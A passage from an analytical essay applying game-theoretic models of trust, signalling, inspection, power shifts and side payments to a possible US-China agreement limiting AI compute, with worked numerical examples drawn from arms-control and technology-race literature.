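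### How doubt spreads

Suppose each government could be one of three types, and both know the odds:

| Type | Probability | Restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Determined | 30% | never |
| Wary | 25% | if its rival is more than 70% likely to restrain |
| Trusting | 45% | if its rival is at least 50% likely to restrain |

Determined governments race, so the chance that a rival will show restraint is at most 70 percent. A wary government needs a higher chance than that to restrain itself, so it races too. This lowers the maximum chance to 45 percent, below the 50 percent that a trusting government needs. Every type therefore races, although 70 percent of governments would have kept an agreement if they were sure their partner would keep it.

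Small changes in the odds can stop this. If 25 percent of governments were determined and 50 percent trusting, a wary government could expect a 75 percent chance of restraint and hold back, and trusting governments would do the same. Mutual racing would still be an equilibrium, but no longer the only one.

Thomas Schelling described such a spiral of suspicion in 1960. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, worked out when it ends in an arms race. In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons (race). Mutual restraint is worth 0. A state that restrains while its rival races loses d. Racing costs c, and racing alone brings a gain μ, so T = μ − c and R = −c. The letters c and d are unrelated to Gan's costs c and d. A state's type is its c, which covers money, politics, prestige and anything else that makes a government more or less reluctant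 to race. The trust threshold becomes (d − c)/(d − μ).

A state whose c is below μ always races. Let F(c) be the probability that a state's cost is c or less. Baliga and Sjöström proved that if

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c,

the only equilibrium is one in which both states race with certainty, however small μ is, as long as it is above zero. They call this the multiplier condition. It means that a state which expects every more eager type to race would lose at least as much, on average, by restraining as it would spend on racing.

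For example, suppose d = 10, μ = 0.1, and c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8. Only 1.25 percent of types would race against a rival certain to restrain. That small risk makes types with costs up to about 0.22 race too, which raises the share to 2.8 percent. The next three rounds of the same reasoning raise it to 4.7, 7.1 and 10 percent, and by the fifteenth round every type races.

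If the probability of facing a determined rival stays at 1.25 percent but every other type has a cost between 5 and 8, racing stops spreading at once, because no other type is close to the point of racing. The two cases differ in how many governments are nearly indifferent, and an agreement's survival may depend more on that number than on the number of true aggressors.

The result holds only if each state is unsure of the other's preferences. In the first example, B's cost is above about 0.22 for 97 percent of types. If such a cost were public knowledge, there would be an equilibrium in which B restrains, as does every type of A except the determined 1.25 percent. A state can therefore gain by making its own preferences known, even if it learns nothing about its rival's.

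Baliga and Sjöström also assume that every type would race if it knew its rival was racing. Fear of catastrophe can make that assumption false. If costs in the example ran from 0 to 12, one type in six would rather hold back alone than join a race. The multiplier condition would then fail, and the spiral would stop. In the only equilibrium, just 5 percent of types would race, even though five in six would still race if they knew their rival was racing.

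In Chicken, doubt has the opposite effect. With the payoffs from the previous section (T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 0.1, S = 0.6), a state restrains only if it thinks its rival is at most 42 percent likely to restrain, so suspicion makes it more careful. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) uses a bargaining model to show that aggression provokes aggression when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a state that expects aggression holds back. Many people expect advanced AI to bring a large first-mover advantage, which would favour a spiral of aggression, but the risk of catastrophe makes conflict more damaging, which favours restraint.

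The 2004 model draws the two states' types independently. This assumption is doubtful here, because governments that read the same research on AI risk would probably hold related views. Baliga and Sjöström cite work by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin suggesting that the result would still hold under a shared influence as long as governments differed enough. Over longer periods, cooperation depends heavily on whether errors come to light. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025), a survey of models in which states misjudge each other, distinguishes public misperceptions, from which states eventually return to cooperation, from private ones, which can trap them in conflict.

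### What talk can repair

Game theorists use "cheap talk" for messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström point out that an arms treaty no one can enforce is cheap talk. They found an equilibrium in which such talk works, provided that states determined to arm are rare. It works even though every state, peaceful or aggressive, wants its rival to show restraint and so has a reason to sound friendly.

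In this equilibrium, the governments most eager to race and those most reluctant to race declare peaceful intentions, while those in between declare hostile ones. If both governments declare hostile intentions, both restrain, since neither is a type that always races. If one declares peaceful intentions and the other hostile ones, both race. If both declare peaceful intentions, reluctant governments restrain and eager ones race.

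Reluctant governments sound peaceful because a hostile message would lead to more races. Eager governments also sound peaceful, because this lets them race against rivals that hold back. Governments in between dislike being exploited more than reluctant ones do, but they do not want to race against everyone. They therefore choose the message that ensures both sides do the same thing.

In the example with costs between 0 and 8, Baliga and Sjöström's equations put about 15 percent of types in the eager group, 7 percent in the middle and 78 percent in the reluctant group. Without talk, both states always race. With talk, both restrain 62 percent of the time, and only one races another 23 percent of the time. If μ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, both restrain about 85 percent of the time.

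In this example, a peaceful message raises the chance that the sender is eager from 15 to 16 percent, because the middle group does not send one. Talk still helps because it removes the types through which doubt would otherwise have spread. However, eager governments sometimes exploit reluctant ones, and Baliga and Sjöström show that this is true of every equilibrium in which talk prevents an otherwise certain race.

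They find the same mixture in history. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany, which rejected it, and the battleship race continued. In 1935 Hitler accepted a limit of 35 percent of the British fleet without intending to keep to it. The test ban treaty of 1963 may have been sincere on both sides. In all three cases Britain or the United States sounded peaceful, but their words alone could not determine how the other side would respond.

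Talking does not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would race whatever the other said, and it does not stop a faulty warning system from reporting attacks that never happened. Even where talking could help, there is also an equilibrium in which the states ignore each other's messages. Acharya and Ramsay (2013) are more pessimistic in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*. In their model, even minor misperceptions can prevent cooperation, and in many situations letting the states talk first does not restore it. Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium also requires both governments to treat an exchange of threats as a reason to relax, which is hard to imagine between Washington and Beijing.

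### Building trust in steps

States' actions can reveal more about their intentions than their words if the actions carry a risk. Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take larger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. Kydd's model is a two-round game in which the stakes can differ between rounds, so the states can deal with a small matter before a large one.

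*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out this game with simple payoffs. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting its rival, 0 from mutual conflict and −1 from being exploited. A hostile state gets 2 from exploiting its rival and 1 from mutual cooperation, and its other payoffs are the same. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, the relative size of its stakes. Each state initially believes that the other is benign with probability t. If the states played only the large round, the trust formula would give a threshold of 50 percent, and two benign states with t = 1/3 would fight.

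With a first round, two benign states can identify each other. Suppose that only benign types cooperate at first, and that both states cooperate in the second round only if both did so in the first. A hostile state that pretends to be benign gives up α in the first round, whatever its rival does, for a chance t of winning 2 in the second. It stops pretending when α ≥ 2t. A benign state that cooperates expects to lose α(1 − 2t) in the first round compared with defecting, and to gain 2t in the second. It takes the risk when α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t). The first step therefore separates the types when

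2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

With t = 1/3, the stakes of the first step must be between 2/3 and 2 times those of the second round. With t = 0.1, they must be between 0.20 and 0.25 times those of the second round. A suitable first step exists at any level of trust above zero, but when trust is low, the states have to judge its size very precisely.

By this reasoning, the hotline for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 reveals little about their intentions, since a government planning a breakout would lose almost nothing by joining it. A temporary halt to the largest training runs would reveal more if each side could check the other's compliance, because a hostile government would have to pass up a real opportunity. But if the halt covered too much, a benign government might not dare to go first.

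Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played for money at Purdue University. The computer assigned each player a type and told both players the odds that the other was benign. As the model predicts, pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were medium. At the lowest stakes, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves in the first round, so cooperating revealed little about a player's type. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85 percent of those moves, but few players cooperated.

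The players cooperated far less than the theory predicts. Even when the chance of a benign partner was two in three, benign pairs cooperated in the second round at most 54 percent of the time, while the model predicts 100 percent. When the chance was one in three, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs ended in conflict, even at medium stakes. Many players assumed the worst. In one setting, players could expect to earn $0.91 if they began by cooperating and $0.65 if they did not, yet some still refused to cooperate. Governments have more time and better advice than students, but they also have more to lose. The experiment gives a reason to expect that small steps will build some trust, but that many well-meaning states will still fail to reach an agreement.

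Strict reciprocity, or answering every move in kind, can also make it harder for states to learn each other's intentions. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which this policy gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate, so their cooperation reveals less about what they want. Threats of retaliation can thus sustain an agreement while leaving each side as unsure of the other as before.

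### When a costly signal separates the types

A signal is costly if the sender gives something up by sending it. Such a signal distinguishes a state that intends to comply from one that intends to cheat only if the complying state would accept that loss and the cheating state would not.

Suppose a complier has the stag-hunt payoffs used above and a cheater has the baseline prisoner's dilemma payoffs (T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0, S = 0.6). A convincing signal makes the rival restrain, and otherwise both race. Being believed then raises the complier's payoff by C − R = 1.8 and the cheater's by T − R = 2.2. A signal that reduces both types' payoffs equally cannot separate them, because the reduction must exceed 2.2 to deter the cheater, but the complier would not accept more than 1.8. A signal would separate them if it reduced the complier's payoff by less than 1.8 and the cheater's by more than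 2.2.

If the penalty instead applies only to cheating, a penalty of 0.7 or more makes the cheater prefer compliance, so both types sign and comply. The rival no longer needs to know which type it faces, though the signature still does not show this.

The kind of cost thus matters as well as its size. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes four kinds by when the state pays and whether its later conduct changes the bill. The examples below apply them to a compute agreement:

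| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of later conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | now | none | paying to set up an inspection agency |
| Installment | later | none | committing to fund the agency every year |
| Tying hands | later | it pays only if it breaks its word | a public promise that would cost a leader votes to break |
| Reducible | now | it recovers the cost by keeping its word | a deposit that it gets back by complying |

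Real actions usually combine several kinds of cost. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost.

Quek tested how people judge each kind of signal with 1,707 American adults recruited online. Participants read about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory and rated, from 0 to 6, how likely it was to carry out the threat. The signal cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale.

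| Cost of the signal | Sunk | Installment | Tying hands | Reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 4.45 | 3.11 |
| 2 | 2.99 | 3.85 | 4.18 | 4.04 |
| 10 | 4.27 | 4.35 | 4.91 | 4.95 |

Low costs made the threat more credible only when they were reducible, and the evidence that even high installment costs helped was weak. Members of the public rated a threat to fight, whereas a compute agreement needs governments to believe a promise to hold back. The results are therefore a weak guide to whether governments would believe that promise, but they suggest that a low-cost gesture may achieve nothing.

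### Reassurance from a state that expects to win

A state's promise of restraint is hardest to believe when that state may soon be able to do as it likes. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine an extreme case in which the United States might develop AI that could threaten any rival's survival, and a rival might start a preventive war to stop it. They ask how the United States could show that it would not use such power. Restraint here concerns how a state uses AI, so a state could practise it without limiting its computing power.

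In their games, state A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal that reduces its payoff by m. B then decides whether to attack, which reduces each side's payoff by w (c in the paper). If B waits, A gains overwhelming power and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive A gains V_D from exploiting it, a restrained A gains nothing, and B loses V_B, which is greater than w. If A does not exploit its power, both get 0.

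Let w = 4, V_D = 10 and V_B = 20. A restrained A would accept a sunk cost of up to 4 to avoid a war. An aggressive A would accept up to 14, because peace also gives it the chance to win 10. The aggressive state can therefore copy any signal that the restrained one would send. Installment costs fail as signals for the same reason.

Tying hands works if A loses m only when it exploits its power. If m is at least 10, even an aggressive A prefers not to exploit it. In this equilibrium, both types send the signal and B waits. B learns nothing about A's type but is safe with either. The condition is m ≥ V_D, both here and for a reducible cost that A gets back by behaving well.

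The two types could send different signals in only one version of the game, where an aggressive A sees leaving its power unused as dangerous because B might catch up, and values the harm from this at r. A tied-hands signal separates the types if r is at least w and m is at least V_D + w, or 4 and 14 with the numbers above. An aggressive state would then rather fight now than promise restraint. Reducible costs can also separate the types if r is large enough, but sunk and installment costs still cannot.

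Patell and Guest name two problems that overwhelming AI would make worse. They call one the power shift. A penalty has to deter A even after A's position has changed completely, when a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial. Other states could lose their ability to punish A, and American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. If V_D rose from 10 to 50 in the example, a penalty of 10 would no longer deter anyone.

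The type shift is a change in A's preferences after it has sent the signal. Elections bring in new leaders, and leaders may want more as they become able to get more. Suppose B is sure that A is restrained today but thinks there is a probability p that A will turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. B waits only if pV_B ≤ w, so p can be at most w/V_B, or 20 percent in the example. If the chance of such a change were 5 percent each year, the cumulative probability would exceed this limit in the fifth year.

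This calculation applies less well to tied hands than Patell and Guest suggest, because a penalty large enough to deter an aggressive government would also deter one that became aggressive later. The problem still matters when B's confidence depends on what it learned about A from the signal, or when the new government values dominance too much for the penalty to deter it.

They regard reducible costs as one of the more promising options and suggest a form of escrow, in which someone else holds a state's property as security. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely as long as it honoured its promise. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Plan A's proposal to build American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada would provide similar collateral, although its purpose is to limit the damage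 if a deal collapses. However, any deposit a government would agree to make might be too small, and a state with overwhelming power might take its property back by force.

A more ambitious idea is to make aggression impossible, for instance by building AI systems that reliably refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest note that no one yet knows how to build such systems, and that a rival would also have to be sure that no other systems existed in secret.

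An attack may be easier to avoid when rivals are uncertain. A rival may doubt that AI can confer overwhelming power, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would use it to destroy others. If B thought these three things were 50, 50 and 60 percent likely, it would see a 15 percent chance of the worst outcome. B would attack only at 20 percent, so A would need only to keep B's fear from growing. A compute agreement that held would have a similar effect, because each side can still respond to a broken promise while neither can gain overwhelming power. The hardest promises to believe would be those about what happens after the agreement ends.

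### Accepting inspection as a signal

Accepting intrusive inspection is riskier for a cheating state than for an honest one, because inspectors may discover the cheating. Acceptance therefore seems to be a signal that only an honest state would send. But inspectors may also learn military or commercial secrets, a risk that honest and dishonest states share equally.

A state's consent to inspection may not reveal whether it would cheat. Suppose that, in the earlier example, inspection lowers the payoff of either the complier or the cheater by 0.2, that a state caught cheating ends up in a mutual race, and that refusing inspection leads to the same race. The complier gets 2.3 by accepting and 0.7 by refusing, so it accepts. The cheater gets 1.0 by refusing and 2.3 by accepting and complying. It can also accept and cheat, which gives it a higher expected payoff than complying if the chance of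 being caught is below about 32 percent. The cheater therefore accepts whatever that chance is, and a rival cannot distinguish it from the complier by its consent.

Inspection would separate these two types only if it lowered each one's payoff by between 1.5 and 1.8 and was also good enough at catching violations. The cheater would then prefer an open race to either complying or cheating, while the complier would still sign. This range is too narrow to be much use to negotiators, who do not know the payoffs. Accepting effective inspections is still evidence that a government does not prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, because a government with that preference would have no reason to accept them.

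Refusal is not clear evidence of bad intentions either, because a government that meant to comply might still refuse if it feared espionage or thought that its rival's inspections would be more intrusive than its own. A state that wanted to reassure its rival could offer access that would place little burden on an honest government but make a secret project much harder, such as unannounced visits to large data centres under rules that keep its AI models confidential. The offer would be better evidence of its intentions if it came before the rival required access, because under a strict bargain a hostile state also has a strong reason to allow access.

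Continuing inspection also helps when a state's preferences change. A costly gesture in 2027 would show little about the government in power in 2032, but inspectors still at work then can report what that government is doing. If it expelled them, that would warn its rival, though possibly late.

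## Unequal capabilities and unequal gains from breaking the agreement

In most of the examples so far, the two states have equal shares of strategic control. In practice, one state will probably be ahead when an agreement begins, and a freeze preserves that lead. The state that is behind therefore gets less from keeping the agreement and has more to gain from a breakout.

### What a freeze is worth to each side

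Gan's baseline can be modified so that when neither side pulls ahead, the leader holds 70 percent of strategic control and the laggard 30 percent. Mutual restraint then yields 0.9 × (1 + 2.8) − 0.2 = 3.22 for the leader and 0.9 × (1 + 1.2) − 0.2 = 1.78 for the laggard. Racing alone yields 3.2 for either, because these formulas give a lone racer all the control, whatever its starting share.

| | Equal states | Leader (70%) | Laggard (30%) |
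|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone (T) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Mutual restraint (C) | 2.5 | 3.22 | 1.78 |
| Mutual racing (R) | 1.0 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Restraining alone (S) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gain from breaking the agreement (T − C) | 0.7 | −0.02 | 1.42 |

The leader's preferences are now just barely those of a Stag Hunt, and the laggard's are those of Chicken. The leader would keep the agreement if the laggard did, but the laggard would break it. This resembles the Subversion world of Roussel and colleagues, in which a capability gap makes the leader willing to pause while the laggard races. Here, however, the leader would respond by racing too, and the laggard would then do slightly better by showing restraint. In the only equilibrium, both states choose at random, with the leader racing about 95 percent of the time and the laggard showing restraint about 98 percent of the time.

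The laggard's reluctance to join a race weakens its bargaining position. If the leader expects the laggard to stand aside, it can get a payoff close to 3.2 without any agreement, so it gains almost nothing by signing one. The laggard also can't deter the leader from breaking out, since it would get 0.52 by racing in reply and 0.6 by doing nothing. Its threat to restart is credible only when its share of control exceeds one third.

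Smaller inequalities also make a pause harder to sustain. Gan calculates how long two states would keep supporting a 36-month pause as growing computing power makes a breakout quicker. With equal shares, they would support it for 18.9 months. This falls to 10.8 months if the leader's share is 55 percent, and to 2.9 months if it is 60 percent. The laggard has more reason to cheat, so deterring it takes more monitoring. It also gains less from cooperation, so it will pay for less monitoring.

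The figure of 3.2 probably overstates the laggard's temptation, because a state that starts from behind may fail to overtake. Suppose its breakout gives it full control with probability v and otherwise leaves it with its 30 percent. Racing alone is then worth 0.96 + 2.24v, and cheating is better than complying only if v is above about 37 percent.

### What side payments can do

The leader could pay the laggard to comply. With a 70–30 split, the laggard needs at least 1.42 to do so, but the leader can give up only 0.02 before it too would rather break out. The two states' payoffs from compliance total 5.0, while the payoffs each could get by breaking out total 6.4, so no transfer alone can make both willing to comply.

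For a transfer to be enough, the two payoffs from compliance must add up to at least as much as the two payoffs from racing alone. In Gan's formulas this means

(1 − p0)(2Y + Z) − 2d ≥ 2(1 − p1)(Y + Z) − 2c.

The shares of control cancel out of the totals, so inequality does not affect whether a workable transfer exists. With the baseline values, one exists when p1 is at least 0.34, the same risk at which two equal states stop gaining from a breakout. If p1 is 0.4, racing alone yields 2.2. The leader would comply without help, but the laggard would still be tempted to break out. Any transfer to the laggard between 0.42 and 1.02 would make both willing to comply.

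At lower risks, payments can still help if inspectors have some chance of catching a cheater. Suppose the leader holds 60 percent of control and a breakout leads to a mutual race if inspectors discover it in time. Without payments, the chance of discovery must be at least 43 percent to deter the laggard and 17 percent to deter the leader. If the leader pays the laggard 0.28 for as long as both comply, a 32 percent chance is enough to deter both. With a 70–30 split, this arrangement no longer works because the laggard would not race in reply, so the leader would face no punishment.

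These sums assume that what the leader gives up is worth as much to the laggard as to the leader. A government may not accept money as a substitute for security, in which case the leader would have to pay more.

### Why a growing lead undermines promises

If payments continue for years, the leader must be willing to keep paying after its position has improved. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analysed bargains between a state that is gaining power and one that is losing it. The declining state can use its strength to secure a good outcome before it weakens. To prevent this, the rising state must promise it at least as much over time. But once the rising state is stronger, it may want to break its promise, and if the shift in power is large and fast enough, it will want to. The declining state foresees this and uses its strength at once, although both states would have done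 better if the promise could be trusted.

Suppose two states divide benefits worth 1 a year for ten years. By starting a conflict today, the declining state could secure 40 percent of the total, but each side would lose 1, leaving the declining state with 3. If it waits, its power will fall so far that from the second year it can claim only 10 percent, so it can count on at most 1.9, which is all of the first year's benefits and a tenth of the rest. The rising state would be willing to promise 35 percent every year, which would give the declining state 3.5 and leave 6.5 for itself, instead of the 5 it would get after a conflict. A year later, however, it would have no reason to give more than 10 percent. If the declining state could still claim 30 percent after the first year, it could count on up to 3.7 and would have no need to start a conflict.

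Powell (2004) found the same failure in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states. It occurs when the parties can make only limited transfers now, cannot commit to future ones, and face a rapidly changing balance of power. In a dispute over AI, "acting now" could mean sabotage, an attack on data centres or an all-out race. If the leader expected to move ahead quickly once development resumed, a mutual freeze would only postpone the problem.

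### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) found that payments to a laggard can fail for a similar reason. In one version of the model, the leader continues its research and pays the laggard to do none. As the gap widens, the laggard has less chance of catching up, until it would not race even if the payments stopped. The leader would then stop paying. The laggard expects this and would resume racing before the gap became that wide, so the leader would stop paying even earlier. Both states reason backwards in this way, so they never begin the deal.

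Their alternative is a pact in which the leader shares knowledge instead of money. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. In return, the laggard gives up research towards "transformative" AI, the breakthrough that ends the race. If either side breaks the pact, both return to racing permanently. Because the gap never grows, the laggard's threat to race stays as strong as it was at the start.

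In Stafford and Trager's example, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the transformative one. Under the pact, that breakthrough is on average 25 periods away. Doing research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period. Each ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period, which the states split if both have it. Once the race ends, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Each state that does research also creates a risk of accidents that lowers both states' expected payoffs by 0.25 each per period.

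The pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more ahead, the leader prefers to stop sharing, because it will probably win anyway. When Stafford and Trager reduced the loser's cost from 4 to 1, the laggard would give up the race at any gap, but the leader had less reason to fear defeat and would not share at any gap, so the pact was impossible.

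Other values give a wider range or none at all. The gap must fall in a middle range when discoveries are frequent, each is unlikely to be transformative, ordinary discoveries bring moderate benefits, and the stakes of winning are high. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a pact. No gap works if they are worth too much, because both sides want to keep the benefits of research for themselves. These results support the existence of a middle range more than any particular number, since governments have no agreed unit for measuring a lead in AI.

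The pact can survive without full monitoring. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard that could do research in secret still complied in some cases, because research is expensive and an accident would expose the violation. When the leader could hide its discoveries, a fixed schedule for sharing them sometimes sustained the pact. However, the leader keeps working towards transformative AI under the pact. In Gan's terms, the pact lowers the risk from p2 to p1, whereas a compute agreement is meant to lower it to p0.

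### Is a wide gap safer than a narrow one?

If an agreement fails, the danger depends partly on how far apart the states are in capability and whether they know it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares races in which states know neither side's capability, only their own, or both. Each state chooses a level of safety, which is the probability that its technology will work without a disaster if it wins the race, but more safety means less speed. Winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − η, where η (eta) stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to both.

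The probability of winning also depends on how decisive the race is. If kᵢ is state i's capability minus its safety level, and kⱼ is the same figure for its rival, state i wins with probability

e^(m·kᵢ)/(e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)).

When m is low, luck matters most. When m is very high, even a tiny advantage decides the race. For that extreme, with η = 0.9 and capabilities equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1.44, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

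| Capabilities | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 20% | 47% | 100% |
| 1.3 and 0.3 | 20% | 32% | 0% |

Revealing capabilities thus has two opposing effects. Rivals give up safety to get ahead if they learn they are level, but they can relax if they learn they are far apart, because the leader will win even with full precautions. Which effect is stronger on average depends on m. In an example with the same η and range of capabilities, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. The unknown case is always at least as safe as the private one, but it is unrealistic because a state usually has some idea of its own capability.

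Emery-Xu and colleagues see both effects in the Cold War. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was slightly behind in space, and it hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. In the missile race, the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal without showing it. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles rapidly. By the time the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviets had only four, it had 40. Disclosure would probably have calmed the missile race. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

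Inspections under a compute agreement would also reveal capabilities. Under this model, if an agreement between nearly equal states collapsed, what they had learned could make them more reckless in the next race. However, the model doesn't include agreements, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information can help states in a lasting relationship cooperate by letting each respond to the other's actions.

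Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when a lagging state would risk deploying unsafe technology. Each state's knowledge rises at random through three levels, and a state can deploy its technology at any time. Deploying the most powerful version it can build causes a disaster with probability δ0. A version one level below its knowledge carries a smaller risk, δ1. A state at the top level can deploy safely. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and defeat lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

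Consider a laggard at the lowest level that would certainly lose by waiting. Let a be the probability that deploying at once settles the race, through either victory or disaster. Its expected loss from deploying is δ0 + (1 − a)e, so it gambles when

e × a > δ0.

If deployment carries a 10 percent risk of disaster and a 40 percent chance of victory, a is 0.5, and the laggard gambles when e is above 0.2. With the same risk of disaster but only a 5 percent chance of victory, it gambles only when e is above 0.67. A laggard is therefore most dangerous when it strongly fears defeat and its technology is good enough to win.

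The full model lets the laggard catch up and the leader make mistakes, but the same product is still decisive. Stafford and colleagues proved the following pattern for cases in which δ1 is low, δ0 is moderate and knowledge advances either slowly or quickly enough:

| e × a | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to 2δ1 | Both wait for safe technology, and there is no risk |
| Between 2δ1 and a threshold τ | The laggard waits, and the risk is higher if it catches up |
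| Above τ | The laggard gambles, and the risk is lower if it catches up |

In one example, where δ0 is 11 percent and δ1 is 1 percent, the threshold τ lies between 0.02 and 0.15. Above this threshold, catching up reduces the danger because a state with more knowledge can deploy the same basic technology at a risk of δ1 instead of δ0.

The two models give different results for close races because they differ in how they represent safety. In the first, more safety always means less speed, so a state with a close rival has a reason to cut safety. In the second, knowledge itself makes a technology safer, and a state's chance of success does not depend on how close its rival is. AI development probably has both features. Under either model, reducing enmity lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged, whereas changing the gap between rivals can raise it.

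### What could make a deal acceptable to the laggard

With the baseline risks, even a laggard with 30 percent of control would sign, because it would get a payoff of 1.78 from an agreement that held and at most about 0.6 from staying out. A laggard that thought AI was harmless and expected to catch up would be harder to persuade. If all the risks were zero and it expected half the control from a race, it would get 2.2 by racing and 2.0 by accepting a freeze at 30 percent.

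One way to persuade a state to accept an agreement is to share the benefits of AI. The main precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union initially proposed only a ban on the spread of weapons. Other states objected to a permanent division between those with weapons and those without, and the final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear energy. Stafford and Trager note that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them.

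The promise of civilian technology seems to have persuaded some states to join. But alliances also discouraged countries from building nuclear weapons, and some studies have found that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. General-purpose AI would be at least as hard to separate from its military uses as nuclear technology.

Even sharing safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example by Stafford and colleagues, both states always deploy their most powerful technology when its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent, but they can both hold back while one is behind if the risk is above about 20 percent. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster by leading both states to deploy. Under a full freeze, the leader makes no new discoveries, so sharing its old ones would eventually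 close the gap between the states.

Letting the laggard narrow the gap is another possible concession. A common ceiling on training would let the laggard catch up to the limit, whereas freezing each side's current position would keep it behind. In the baseline, moving from a 70–30 split to equal shares cuts the laggard's gain from a breakout from 1.42 to 0.7. It also gives the laggard a credible threat to restart. But the leader's gain from a breakout rises from −0.02 to 0.7, and the leader would have to give up its advantage. Closer rivals also have less time to respond to a breakout. Stafford and colleagues warn that helping a weak laggard may first make it capable enough to gamble, and suggest reducing enmity might work better.

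The leader could also threaten to punish a laggard that refused. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. In the 70–30 example, a penalty of 1.42 for breaking the agreement would be enough to make the laggard comply. Unlike a side payment, a threat that worked would not require the leader to give up anything.

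However, the threat may not be credible. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* points out that China has reduced its dependence on the American market and has shown it will withhold critical minerals in return. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would also cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. By the end of 2025, the Trump administration was already avoiding new export controls and sanctions for fear of upsetting a trade truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026).

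Washington would also have to decide how to use its existing chip controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly. If the United States gave up the controls for unrelated concessions, it could no longer offer to relax them in return for a compute agreement.

Because of the power shift that Patell and Guest describe, trade penalties could deter a breakout only if they took effect early enough to stop it or if its success was doubtful. In the 70–30 example, the laggard cannot deter the leader by threatening to race, but it could threaten to cut off materials the leader needs, as China could with the critical minerals it controls.

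## Deterring violations by the threat of ending cooperation

A state can punish a violation by no longer complying itself, without imposing trade penalties or restricting critical minerals. The threat to do so needs no outside enforcer. It deters violations only if the victim could still race afterwards and the potential violator cares enough about the years that follow.

### How much patience an agreement needs

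Suppose two states play the basic game again and again, so that T, C, R and S are now payoffs per period. Both follow the grim trigger of RAND's model, so any violation leads both to race for good. Let δ (delta), the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. A state that always complies gets C in every period, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A state that breaks the agreement gets T once and R from then on, which is worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good when

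δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the baseline payoffs of 3.2, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32, which is a low threshold. A period lasts as long as a violation can go unanswered, so a government that values each year's benefits at 90 percent of the previous year's would still comply if violations could go unanswered for ten years. With a 60–40 split of strategic control, the leader needs a discount factor of only 0.17 and the laggard needs 0.43.

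Leaders may be less patient than this. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) lists unstable governments, elections and domestic pressure among the reasons they discount the future. Suppose a leader has a 25 percent chance of losing office each year and cares only about what happens while in office. The yearly discount factor then falls from 0.9 to about 0.68, and the leader would break the agreement if a violation could go unanswered for about three years.

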